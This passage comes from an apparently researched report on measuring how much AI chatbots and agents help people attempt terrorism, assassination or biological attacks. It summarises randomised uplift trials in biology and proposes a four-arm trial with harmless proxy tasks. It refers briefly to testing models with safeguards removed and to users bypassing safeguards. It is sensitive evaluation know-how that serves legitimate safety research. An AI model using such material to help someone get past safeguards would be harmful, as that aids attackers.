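| 50% | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A doubling of attacks would show up quickly even with this much clustering. A rise of 10% or 20% could go undetected for decades, although in a country with 50 attacks a year it would mean five or ten more each year.

Real counts can be even more erratic. EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* cites a European Commission series with 120 terrorist incidents in 2023 and 58 in 2024. If the true rate had been the same in both years and incidents were independent, the two counts would typically differ by about 13. They differed by 62. The underlying rate may have fallen, incidents may have clustered, or countries may have changed what they reported. The 52% drop is more than twice the size of the 20% change a researcher would be looking for. It is also the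 opposite of the increase expected from greater use of AI, but it is not good evidence that chatbots prevent terrorism.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so comparing the nine years before and after it would cover about 2014 to 2031. The earlier period includes the rise and fall of Islamic State's territory in Iraq and Syria, which changed the number of attacks in Europe by far more than 20% in some years. The later period would include both simple chatbots and much more capable systems. Adding countries would raise the number of attacks and shorten the wait, but a war or an ideological movement can affect many countries at once, so ten countries do not provide ten times as much independent evidence as one.

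For assassination, a rise would take far longer to detect. The Secret Service study found about 1.5 attacks or near-attacks a year on prominent people in the United States. At that rate, detecting a 20% rise would take about 280 years of data on each side of the comparison, and a doubling would take about 15.

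## What have controlled trials of uplift found in biology?

In a controlled trial, researchers decide who gets the AI, so they can compare people with and without it instead of waiting decades for attack statistics to change. A trial can show whether AI helps people do something they couldn't do before, but not how many people would attempt an attack. Most such trials of dangerous skills have been in biology.

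Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biological risk from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. An engineered disease could spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper equipment and materials have made biology more accessible. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, developers used to rule out danger by showing that models did worse than experts on biology questions. They can no longer do so, because in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers needed human participants to find out whether a beginner could turn such answers into results.

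### How a trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI being tested. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated or skilled might choose the AI, and researchers would credit it with their ability. The participants without it, called the control arm, usually have ordinary internet access, because a person without AI would still have a search engine. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, and the graders don't know who had AI. Researchers often use a proxy task, which is harmless but requires the same skills as a dangerous task.

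Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025, without being taught the techniques. Filters blocked AI tools in the control arm, including the AI summaries on search pages. Staff assessed samples from both arms mixed together under code names. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't choose the most striking result afterwards. But the participants knew which arm they were in, which may have affected their effort or confidence.

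### Four trials with different answers

In the earliest of the four main trials, run in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, teams wrote plans for an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan, and experts from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to work on entirely at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

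| Trial | Participants | AI tested | Task | Internet only | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Models of summer 2023 | Written plan | – | – | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Anthropic | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4 | Written plan | Average score 25% | Average score 63% | 2.53 times |
| Anthropic | 8–10 per group | Claude Sonnet 4 | Written plan | Average score 25% | Average score 42% | 1.70 times |
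| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly models of early to mid-2025 | Problems on a computer | About 5% correct | About 17% correct | 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | 0.79 times (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |

The p-value of 0.64 means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's in 64% of such trials. It is not the probability that the AI was useless.

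Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure appears to be an odds ratio, since they label its interval as one. Novices gave about one right answer for every 19 wrong ones without AI, and about one for every five with it. Their accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so it was 3.4 times as high. Much of the evidence also comes from only ten people, who answered questions from six of the eight problem sets. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order.

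The ratios can't be used to rank the trials, because one compares average marks, another the odds of a right answer, and another the share of people who finished. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was the strictest, since it required participants to complete three separate tasks. Four participants with AI completed all three, as did five without it.

Their results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI arm had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when they counted every participant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because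 someone who gets stuck early in a task also misses the later steps.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so a modest benefit is more likely than none. AI helped most with getting started, while most participants failed at harder steps later on, which may be why it did not raise the number of people who finished.

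### How the comparison can decide the result

Novices did better with AI on seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight sets of problems. On the other, a virology design task, they scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Both groups had been given the paper that described the method, so they didn't have to search for it, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the AI's advantage. Refusals by the models and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task, so the result can't be attributed to the paper alone. But it suggests that some of the AI's apparent expertise in these trials is help with finding the right document.

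The control group's score matters even more when researchers report a ratio. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Since the control group averaged 25%, the ratio would have been only 4 even if everyone with AI had written a perfect plan. If the control group had averaged 20% and the group using Claude Opus 4 had scored the same as it did, the ratio would have been 3.15 instead of 2.53. In a group of eight to ten people, one or two unusually good or bad plans could shift the average by those five percentage points. Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out the higher level of risk, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

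Some trials compare one AI with another. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices write a plan more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. This comparison measures only what releasing Beam would add, so it could show no uplift even if both models helped far more than a search engine.

Results may also depend on whether the AI has safeguards. Anthropic removed its model's safeguards for the trial, and Hong and colleagues used models without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Their results show what the models could contribute, which may be more than an ordinary customer would get. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the participants with AI used models with safeguards, and 89.6% of them gave no indication that the safeguards had caused them difficulty, though some may never have had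 a request refused.

### Why a null result in a small trial is weak evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience were given a three-day task. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

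This gap could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. With groups this small, only an extreme difference is statistically significant. Even if all five people with AI and only two of the others had finished, the same calculation would give 8%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

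The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, which turned out to be too few because fewer of them completed the three tasks than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the control arm and 40% in the AI arm. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that these respondents forecast completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Using the actual completion rate in the control arm, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

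A rough calculation from the nine people who finished gives a 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate, from ten percentage points worse to seven points better. The null result is therefore good evidence against the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. But it doesn't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

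A task's difficulty affects what a trial can detect. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no uplift, but everyone did well, including those who had only the internet, so AI had little room to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. But if almost nobody in either arm finishes, as happened in Hong and colleagues' trial, a moderate effect is also undetectable. Recording progress through each step, which both teams did, reduces the problem.

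### Why written plans and laboratory work give different results

A grader can give a written plan partial credit, but a laboratory procedure fails if one necessary step is wrong. Claude Opus 4 raised the average score in Anthropic's trial from 25% to 63%, yet every participant's plan contained critical failures. Cutting the number of critical failures in a plan from eight to four would greatly improve its score, but the plan still wouldn't work.

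Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, practised skill that is hard to put into words. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants in both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that text can only describe. Beginners may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. In one task, participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested unsuitable materials.

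Some participants used the AI badly or hardly at all. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants given AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often outscored novices using them, for example by 49% to 25% on one set of molecular biology questions. Training people to use the models better might therefore increase uplift. But Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells. This result is hard to interpret because participants who were struggling may have asked more questions.

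*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, contrasts the two large studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, problems and measures of success. A cleaner test would have the same people plan a procedure and then carry it out, so that researchers could see how much of the improvement in planning carried over to the physical work.

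The size of the effect in the laboratory trial shouldn't be assumed to apply to other kinds of physical acts. If most adults can already do something, the control arm will do well and AI can add little. If the act takes years of practice, like playing the violin, advice alone may also add little. AI should help most when people are physically able to do each step but don't know which steps are needed or in what order, as when assembling a bookcase. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain equipment or deal with suppliers.

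### Newer models and agents

Trials go out of date quickly. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four leading models came out while it was running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each new model.

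RAND's null result with 2023 models and the later gains on written plans are consistent with models becoming more helpful, but the trials also differed in other ways. Anthropic's figures allow a better comparison because Anthropic repeated the same kind of trial. After Deloitte updated its marking scheme and applied it to the earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53, compared with 2.53 for the newer Claude Opus 4.

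In 2026 Anthropic tested stronger models with more experienced people. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and ten with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

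Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with more tools and no biologist. The agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, and its protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that people wrote with the same model. The agent was at least comparable to the assisted biologists on this task, but five runs are too few to show that it was better. A trial that measures only how much a chatbot improves a person's work could understate what that person could get by giving the whole task to an agent. No group in the trial directed agents, so the trial can't show whether people would have caught the agent's mistakes or added their own.

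For its next major model, Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair for a strategy to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. If specialist knowledge made no difference, chance alone would give that result one time in five. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI instead of 16 hours, but every pair had AI, so the exercise could not test that estimate or measure uplift.

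Gupta and colleagues' own trial, of an Amazon model before its release, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans. It measured help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. One group wrote plans with the model and two wrote them without it. On a second day, one of those two revised its plans with the model. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan confirmed a material gain only for radiological plans. The design measures help with new plans better than help with revisions, because no group revised its plans without the model. Any improvement on the second day could have come partly from having more time to think.

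### Standards for running and reporting trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Under these principles, a trial should measure the ability that matters and be designed so that any difference can be attributed to the AI. Researchers should state to whom and to what their findings apply, have enough statistical evidence for their claims, and publish enough for others to check their work.

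Some of the advice is specific to AI. Researchers should watch for control participants who use AI anyway, as four of the 76 in Hong and colleagues' control arm admitted doing. They should also keep the model version fixed during the trial. This makes the result easier to interpret, but a long trial may then be testing a model that attackers have already replaced.

The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This would prevent many false alarms, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a given effect. A small trial with the stricter threshold could be falsely reassuring, which matters when missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The guidelines also call for estimates with confidence intervals, which are more useful here because they show how large an effect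 the trial has not ruled out.

Organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways, so readers learn little from the term "uplift study". Under the guidelines, researchers should specify the population, task, setting and AI system that their findings cover. A clear description would also name the outcome and the comparison. Described this way, Hong and colleagues' main finding is that access to leading mid-2025 models did not significantly change how many novices completed three laboratory tasks in eight weeks, compared with internet access alone.

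STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, covers tests of the models themselves, beginning with chemical and biological threats. Its criteria, in six areas, are meant to make results easier to compare and reproduce. Gupta and colleagues note that STREAM's creators found no developer's report that met all the criteria. The standard explicitly excludes randomised trials with people. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, the checklist medical researchers use to report such trials.

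## How should a study of uplift to targeted violence be designed?

The biology trials compared people with and without AI on work that needs specialist knowledge. Targeted violence usually needs less of it, so a study would need different tasks. It would also have to cover agents and robots as well as chatbots. The rules below for assigning participants, grading and registration come from published guidelines, and the methods for studying offenders' choices come from criminology. The combination of four arms, the proxy tasks, and the measures of distance, delay, attribution and cost are new proposals that nobody has tested.

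### The quantity and the population

The study would mainly measure how much giving people AI changes the share who finish a harmless project by a deadline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating the result, which here might read: "Among adults without specialist training, access to [named agent] changed the share who finished within two weeks by X percentage points (95% interval: Y to Z), compared with internet access alone." Researchers would count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who were given AI but never opened it. Dropping those people would mean comparing only those keen enough to use the AI with everyone in the internet-only group.

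Researchers need to learn how AI affects people who intend violence, but they cannot recruit them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies. Researchers studying misuse have to rely on stand-ins such as students and professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's. A broad sample of adults would be better than students alone, and researchers could then give more weight to participants who resemble known attackers in age, education and work experience. Weighting corrects only for recorded differences, so it can't correct for intent. A trial restricted to adults would also leave out teenagers, who carried out several of the known AI-linked attacks.

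Participants' skill with AI also affects how much uplift a trial finds. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might do well after six months of practice. Researchers should therefore decide whether to measure what people can achieve with AI now or what they could achieve once they are used to it. The difference is probably largest for agents. *Assistant or Actor* (2026) studied 20 computer science students who had all used ChatGPT but had little experience of letting an AI send emails or run commands for them. If even these students were new to delegating, most trial participants will need practice before they start. The other arms should get equal practice time with their own tools, or the trial will partly measure the effect of training.

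### What each arm isolates

Researchers would record participants' skills and experience with AI, then randomly assign them to four arms balanced on both.

| Arm | What participants can use | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Ordinary websites, with AI features blocked | – |
| Chatbot | The same, plus a chatbot without tools | Information and advice |
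| Agent | The same, plus an agent that can browse, write code, send messages and make small payments | Having the AI do the work |
| Agent with robot | The same, plus the agent's control of a simulated robot | Physical action by the AI |

All three AI arms should use the same underlying model. Otherwise a better model could look like a benefit of tools.

Every arm of the trial should have the same simulated robot with manual controls, and the AI should be able to operate it only in the last arm, which tests robots. If only that arm had a robot, everyone else would score zero on any task that required one, and the trial would measure the value of owning a robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a small precedent, randomly split eight employees who were not robotics experts into two teams that tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long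 as the other. But each team worked together, so the experiment compared only two teams, and a single capable person could have accounted for the difference.

Researchers can test a model without safeguards to estimate how much it could help someone who had bypassed them or was using an altered open-weight model, or with safeguards to estimate how much it would help an ordinary customer. Harmless tasks work well only for the first estimate, because safeguards seldom react to requests for help with errands. Vetted staff would have to test separately how often the safeguards stop comparable harmful requests.

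Researchers can then combine the two results. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and 20% with an unrestricted agent, and that safeguards would stop 60% of users from getting any help. Overall success would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%, so the uplift would be four percentage points instead of ten. This assumes that people who get past safeguards benefit as much as everyone else, but they may be more skilled than average and need the help less.

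### Harmless tasks with the same structure

Romero-Severson and colleagues list five requirements for a proxy task, in order of importance. It must be safe even when a beginner makes mistakes. Few people should be able to complete it without AI, a property they call resolution. It should represent the resources of the attacker that the researchers have in mind, divide into segments that people can attempt separately, and have outcomes that don't depend on an observer's opinion. Three tasks could meet these requirements:

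- **Planning to a deadline.** Participants plan a day out for a group on a fixed budget, and must revise the plan when a venue or a train becomes unavailable.
- **Coordinating errands remotely.** Participants direct two paid helpers in another town, who collect some books and deliver them to the research team's office.
- **Moving objects.** Participants use the simulated robot to sort coloured blocks in a cluttered room.

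The main outcome is whether a participant completes all three. A pilot should set the difficulty so that about one person in ten does this without AI, since the largest biology trial lost much of its statistical power because too few people finished. Graders should judge the plans without knowing who had AI.

Researchers should record success at every step, because help matters most where people would otherwise fail. But if a failure ends the attempt, the later steps are tested only on people who passed the earlier ones. In Romero-Severson and colleagues' pilot, nine of the ten participants completed the first day's work on their first attempt, four of those nine completed the second day's, and all four completed the third. The last day may have been easy, or the people who would have struggled with it may already have failed. Researchers can find out by moving everyone who fails a step to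 the start of the next one, with the earlier work done correctly for them. The main outcome still comes from what participants achieve without a restart, and the restarts show how those who failed would have done on the later steps.

### Measuring distance, delay, attribution and cost

| Feature | Measure |
|---|---|
| Distance | Success rate in person minus success rate from elsewhere, on the same task |
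| Delay | Success rate when participants must give their last instruction a day before the deadline |
| Attribution | Share of attempts that reviewers trace to the right participant from ordinary records |
| Cost | Money spent plus participants' hours at a fixed wage, divided by the number of successes |

The distance measure needs an extra group who run the errands or sort real blocks themselves. If 80% of them succeed, compared with 20% of people working remotely without AI, distance lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points. An agent that raised remote success to 35% would reduce that gap to 45 points.

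To test the effect of delay, participants would stop all communication a day early in a second round of errands. Those without an agent could still leave instructions with their helpers, so the comparison would show whether an agent handles unexpected events better than a human helper.

Attribution is the most delicate of the four measures. Researchers should never ask participants to conceal their role, because participants would get practice in concealment and the results would serve as advice on how to do it. The measure therefore covers only the traces that people leave when they aren't trying to hide their role. Researchers could use it to show that agents create useful records by default, but not to estimate how well a careful attacker could avoid leaving them.

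Researchers should divide total cost by the number of successes because AI can make each attempt more expensive but each success cheaper. If AI raises the cost of an attempt from $50 to $60 and the success rate from 10% to 20%, the cost per success falls from $500 to $300. Researchers should report lead time separately.

### How many participants?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, at the 5% significance level, each arm needs approximately:

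**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196**

The formula is the same as for attack statistics, except that the second bracket is the sum of the variances of two yes-or-no outcomes. The study therefore needs about 200 people per arm, or 800 in total. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

The number depends heavily on the size of the effect and the standard of proof. The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims:

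| Rise in success | People per arm at the 5% level | People per arm at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,160 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 10% to 30% | 60 | 100 |

Comparing one AI arm with another is harder. If 20% succeed with a chatbot and 25% with an agent, detecting the difference takes about 1,100 people in each arm. A trial with 200 per arm could show that agents help more than the internet but leave it unclear whether they help more than chatbots. Pooling the two agent arms would help a little, because both have the same useful tools for planning and errands.

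Shared helpers also reduce the information each participant adds. If each pair of helpers served ten participants, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need 45% more people, for a total of about 290 per arm. Researchers should also allow for dropouts.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Participants need a reason to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) doesn't cover trials with people in its formal criteria, but it gives provisional advice on them and warns that incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on performance. A bonus for finishing would bring participants' effort a little closer to that of a determined attacker, but it would also tempt people in the internet-only arm to use AI at home.

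If even one person in ten in the arm without AI secretly used it as effectively as the AI arm did, that arm's success rate would rise from 10% to 11%, and the trial would need about 250 people per arm instead of 200. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops and, at the end, letting them admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Researchers can use those admissions to gauge how much cheating occurred, but the main analysis should still count everyone in their original arm.

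The AI can change during a trial. One interviewee noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, and no longer had access to the earlier version. Researchers should get the provider to keep one version available throughout, or use an open-weight model, which they can store themselves.

Participants will know whether they have AI, as in the largest biology trial. Any effect of that knowledge arguably belongs in the result, because attackers also know when they are using AI. In a drug trial, researchers would want to remove such an effect.

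### Can the results be trusted to carry over?

Criminologists have faced a similar problem with simulated burglary. In a 2015 study, Claire Nee and her colleagues asked six former burglars and six students to carry out mock burglaries in a real house and in a virtual copy of it. Participants behaved almost identically in both, and the former burglars were easy to tell from the students. The sample was small, but a study of uplift could use the same method by having some participants do the errands and move the blocks both in simulation and in reality.

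A larger experiment tested whether real experience affects how people behave in a simulation. *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) compared 56 experienced burglars, 50 other prisoners and 55 people from the community in a virtual street. Before entering a house, the burglars covered an average of 115 metres and the community group 80, in about the same time. The researchers read this as a sign of expertise. The evidence is slightly circular, because they decided who counted as an expert partly from what people said during the virtual burglary.

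The same experiment shows how a plausible measure can mislead. The community group stole goods worth an average of €2,927 and the burglars €2,571. The difference was not statistically significant, so judging skill by the value of the haul would have shown no benefit from years of practice. Nee and colleagues consider the community group's haul unrealistic because it included large, obvious objects that experienced burglars avoid. The simulation let people take as many things as they liked, which removed much of the disadvantage of taking bulky goods.

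A simulated robot could hide difficulties in the same way. In Project Fetch, the team without Claude got stuck connecting to the robot dog, according to Ilie, Freeman and Troy, who later repeated part of the experiment. A simulation that starts with the robot already connected would leave out a step where AI made a large difference. It might also leave out slipping grippers and sagging arms, and so make robots look more useful than they are.

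Researchers could ask specialists to judge the tasks before the trial starts, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed, and to state what each possible result would imply about the real world. It would then be harder to blame an unwelcome result on a poor proxy. Under the new proposal, researchers would also check the tasks by comparing the steps at which participants fail with those at which real plots failed, using records of failed and foiled attacks. The tasks are a poor substitute if, for example, participants mostly fail at arithmetic but real plots mostly collapse when the attacker has to deal with other people.

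No check can reproduce fear, guilt or the danger of arrest, and helpers who collect books have no reason to refuse, so the trial would measure competence under calm conditions. A result of no uplift would apply only to these tasks. The interviewee who suggested consulting specialists also pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule it out on routes that nobody studied.

### Studying choices as well as performance

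Even a perfect performance trial could not show whether AI leads new people to become attackers or only gives existing attackers another way to attack, because researchers assign the task and participants don't decide whether to attempt it. Three other research methods can provide some evidence about that decision.

Hypothetical scenarios are the cheapest. Respondents read about a situation and say what they would do, while researchers randomly vary the details, such as whether the person must be present, the chance of being identified, the cost and the time until the result. The offence should be minor, such as damaging a neighbour's fence after a dispute. To measure displacement, half of the respondents would have the option of paying someone else to do it remotely and half would not. With invented figures for 1,000 people in each half:

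| Choice | Remote option absent | Remote option present |
|---|---|---|
| Do it in person | 200 | 150 |
| Have it done remotely | – | 90 |
| Do nothing | 800 | 760 |

Of the 90 who chose the remote option, about 50 would otherwise have acted in person and 40 would have done nothing, so about 56% switched from acting in person. Researchers cannot calculate this share from attack records. The estimate assumes that adding the remote option does not lead anyone who would otherwise have acted to do nothing.

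Asking ordinary volunteers whether they would kill someone would reveal almost nothing. Suppose one adult in 100,000 would seriously consider it, and 1% of respondents say yes carelessly or as a joke. A survey of 10,000 people would then get about 100 false yeses and probably no true ones. Anyone who really intended to kill would also have good reason to say no. If access to AI doubled the number who said yes, that would most likely reflect a change in how people answered the question, not in how many would kill.

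Some simulations test convicted offenders. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*, van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2020) had 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 students scout a virtual neighbourhood. Some participants met nobody, while others met a resident who was absorbed in a phone call, watched them, or asked whether they needed help. The resident's presence deterred both groups, and a more attentive resident added very little deterrence. Participants also said whether they would have committed a burglary there at that moment, and whether they would have done so later. Comparing the two answers could reveal displacement in time. If a resident makes people less willing now but no less willing later, the resident has probably only postponed the burglary.

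A study can vary participants' beliefs as well as their surroundings. *Virtual Burglary*, a 2017 experiment by van Gelder and colleagues, manipulated how likely 77 male students thought they were to be caught. According to Nee and colleagues, those who believed the risk was higher stole fewer items and left sooner. A study of AI could similarly test whether people act more boldly when they believe an agent hides their role, whether or not it does.

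Researchers can learn why people switch or give up by asking them straight afterwards. In *Virtual Reality-Based Retrospective Think-Aloud (VR-RTA)*, 200 imprisoned burglars scouted virtual neighbourhoods while equipment tracked their eye movements, then watched a recording and explained their decisions. Someone who abandoned a simulated offence could say whether it had seemed too difficult or had begun to feel wrong, so researchers could distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of resolve.

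Independent replications are needed because Otte's *Assessing the deterrent effect of symbolic guardianship through neighbourhood watch signs* also reports on 181 burglars and 172 non-offenders, apparently the same people who met the virtual residents. Replications should be easier now that the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law lists an open-access virtual environment for such research, released in 2025.

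Attackers are rarer than burglars, often want revenge rather than money, and may not survive to offend again. The burglary simulations are therefore best for testing general ideas, such as whether the option to delegate attracts people who would otherwise have stopped. Researchers should not ask violent offenders to rehearse violence to make the simulations more realistic.

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) asks whether theories of crime developed for humans can explain the behaviour of AI agents that interact with one another. The same doubt applies to displacement when an agent chooses the method, since a person might give the agent only a goal and accept whatever it suggests. Studies of how people choose a method should record which decisions the person made and which they left to the AI.

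Experiments cannot measure some quantities, such as how many people intend violence, so a study must rely on structured expert judgement for these. In a well-known method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate. They do the same for test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight. Threat assessors, investigators and former extremists could estimate how many of every 100 people who attack with an agent's help would have attacked without one. The test questions matter because even experts can be wrong. Forecasters expected far more people to finish the largest biology trial than did. Good answers about past crime would still be only indirect evidence of good judgement about agents.

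### Measuring help for threat assessors

AI may also help the people who try to prevent attacks, so a study that measured only how much it helps attackers could overstate the net risk. A separate part of the study should randomly assign professional threat assessors to review the same case files with or without AI. The files could be disguised versions of closed cases, some about people who went on to attack and some about people who never did. This part would measure how many of the future attackers the assessors identify, how many other people they wrongly flag, and how long they take.

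The study should use its accuracy figures to estimate how many people assessors would flag, rightly and wrongly, in a realistic caseload. Suppose ten of 1,000 files describe dangerous people. Without AI, assessors identify 60% of the dangerous people and wrongly flag 2% of the others. With AI, they identify 80% and wrongly flag 4%. They find eight dangerous people instead of six, but false alarms double from about 20 to 40, which may take up time they need for those eight. To keep the trial affordable, its files would have to contain a much higher proportion of dangerous people, and that may make assessors more suspicious than they are at work. Closed cases also include only people whom somebody noticed.

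### From trial results to expected harm

Estimating a change in real attacks from a result on proxy tasks requires an assumption about how the effect carries over. Suppose that AI raises success in the trial from 10% to 20%, and that half of real attempts already succeed. If AI adds the same ten percentage points to real attempts, 60% would succeed. If it multiplies the odds of success by 2.25, as in the trial, 69% would. If it doubles the success rate, every attempt would succeed, which is implausible. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 200 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point rise runs from about three points to 17.

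A single figure would hide all this, so each factor in the expected-harm formula should have a range. In this invented example, each number is the factor's value with AI divided by its value without AI:

| Factor | Low | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 0.95 | 1.10 | Expert judgement |
| Share who attempt | 0.90 | 1.30 | Scenarios, simulations, threat-assessor trial |
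| Share who succeed | 1.00 | 1.40 | Proxy-task trial |
| Harm per success | 0.80 | 1.20 | Attack records, expert judgement |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.68 and multiplying the high values gives 2.40, so expected harm could be anywhere from 32% lower with AI to 140% higher. But all four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the product runs from about 8% lower to 78% higher, with a middle value of 28% higher. This calculation assumes that the logarithm of each factor follows a normal distribution. The factors probably aren't independent, since more people may try when success looks easier, so a realistic range lies between these two ranges.

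Even if a trial measured the change in the success rate exactly, and the result fell at the middle of its range, the 90% range would still run from about 3% lower to 70% higher. Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from how many people attempt an attack and how much harm each successful attack does. That is a reason to spend part of the budget on studying people's choices instead of putting it all into a larger trial.

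### Ethics, registration and publication

An ethics board should review the whole study. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review even where the law doesn't require it. Participants should know that the research concerns the misuse of AI, that software records what they do, and that they can leave at any time. Pay should be fair but not so high that people feel unable to refuse. The helpers who run errands are participants too and need the same protection and guaranteed payment.

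The studies of choice carry more risk for participants. Scenarios about revenge may upset someone who has been a victim. Researchers also need a plan for participants who disclose a real intention to hurt somebody, and they need to explain it in the consent form. Nee and colleagues read all the documents aloud so that nobody had to admit to trouble reading, and told participants afterwards where to find support. The prisoners felt somewhat less comfortable during the simulation than the community group did. None of the 106 prisoners said that it would make them consider burglary again, but that result is still compatible with an effect on almost 3% of such people, and some may not have wanted to admit that they would consider it.

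The researchers should register the study publicly in advance, stating its arms, main outcome, sample size and planned analysis. If some task details seem too sensitive to publish, the researchers can deposit them before the trial with an independent body, which can later confirm that nothing changed.

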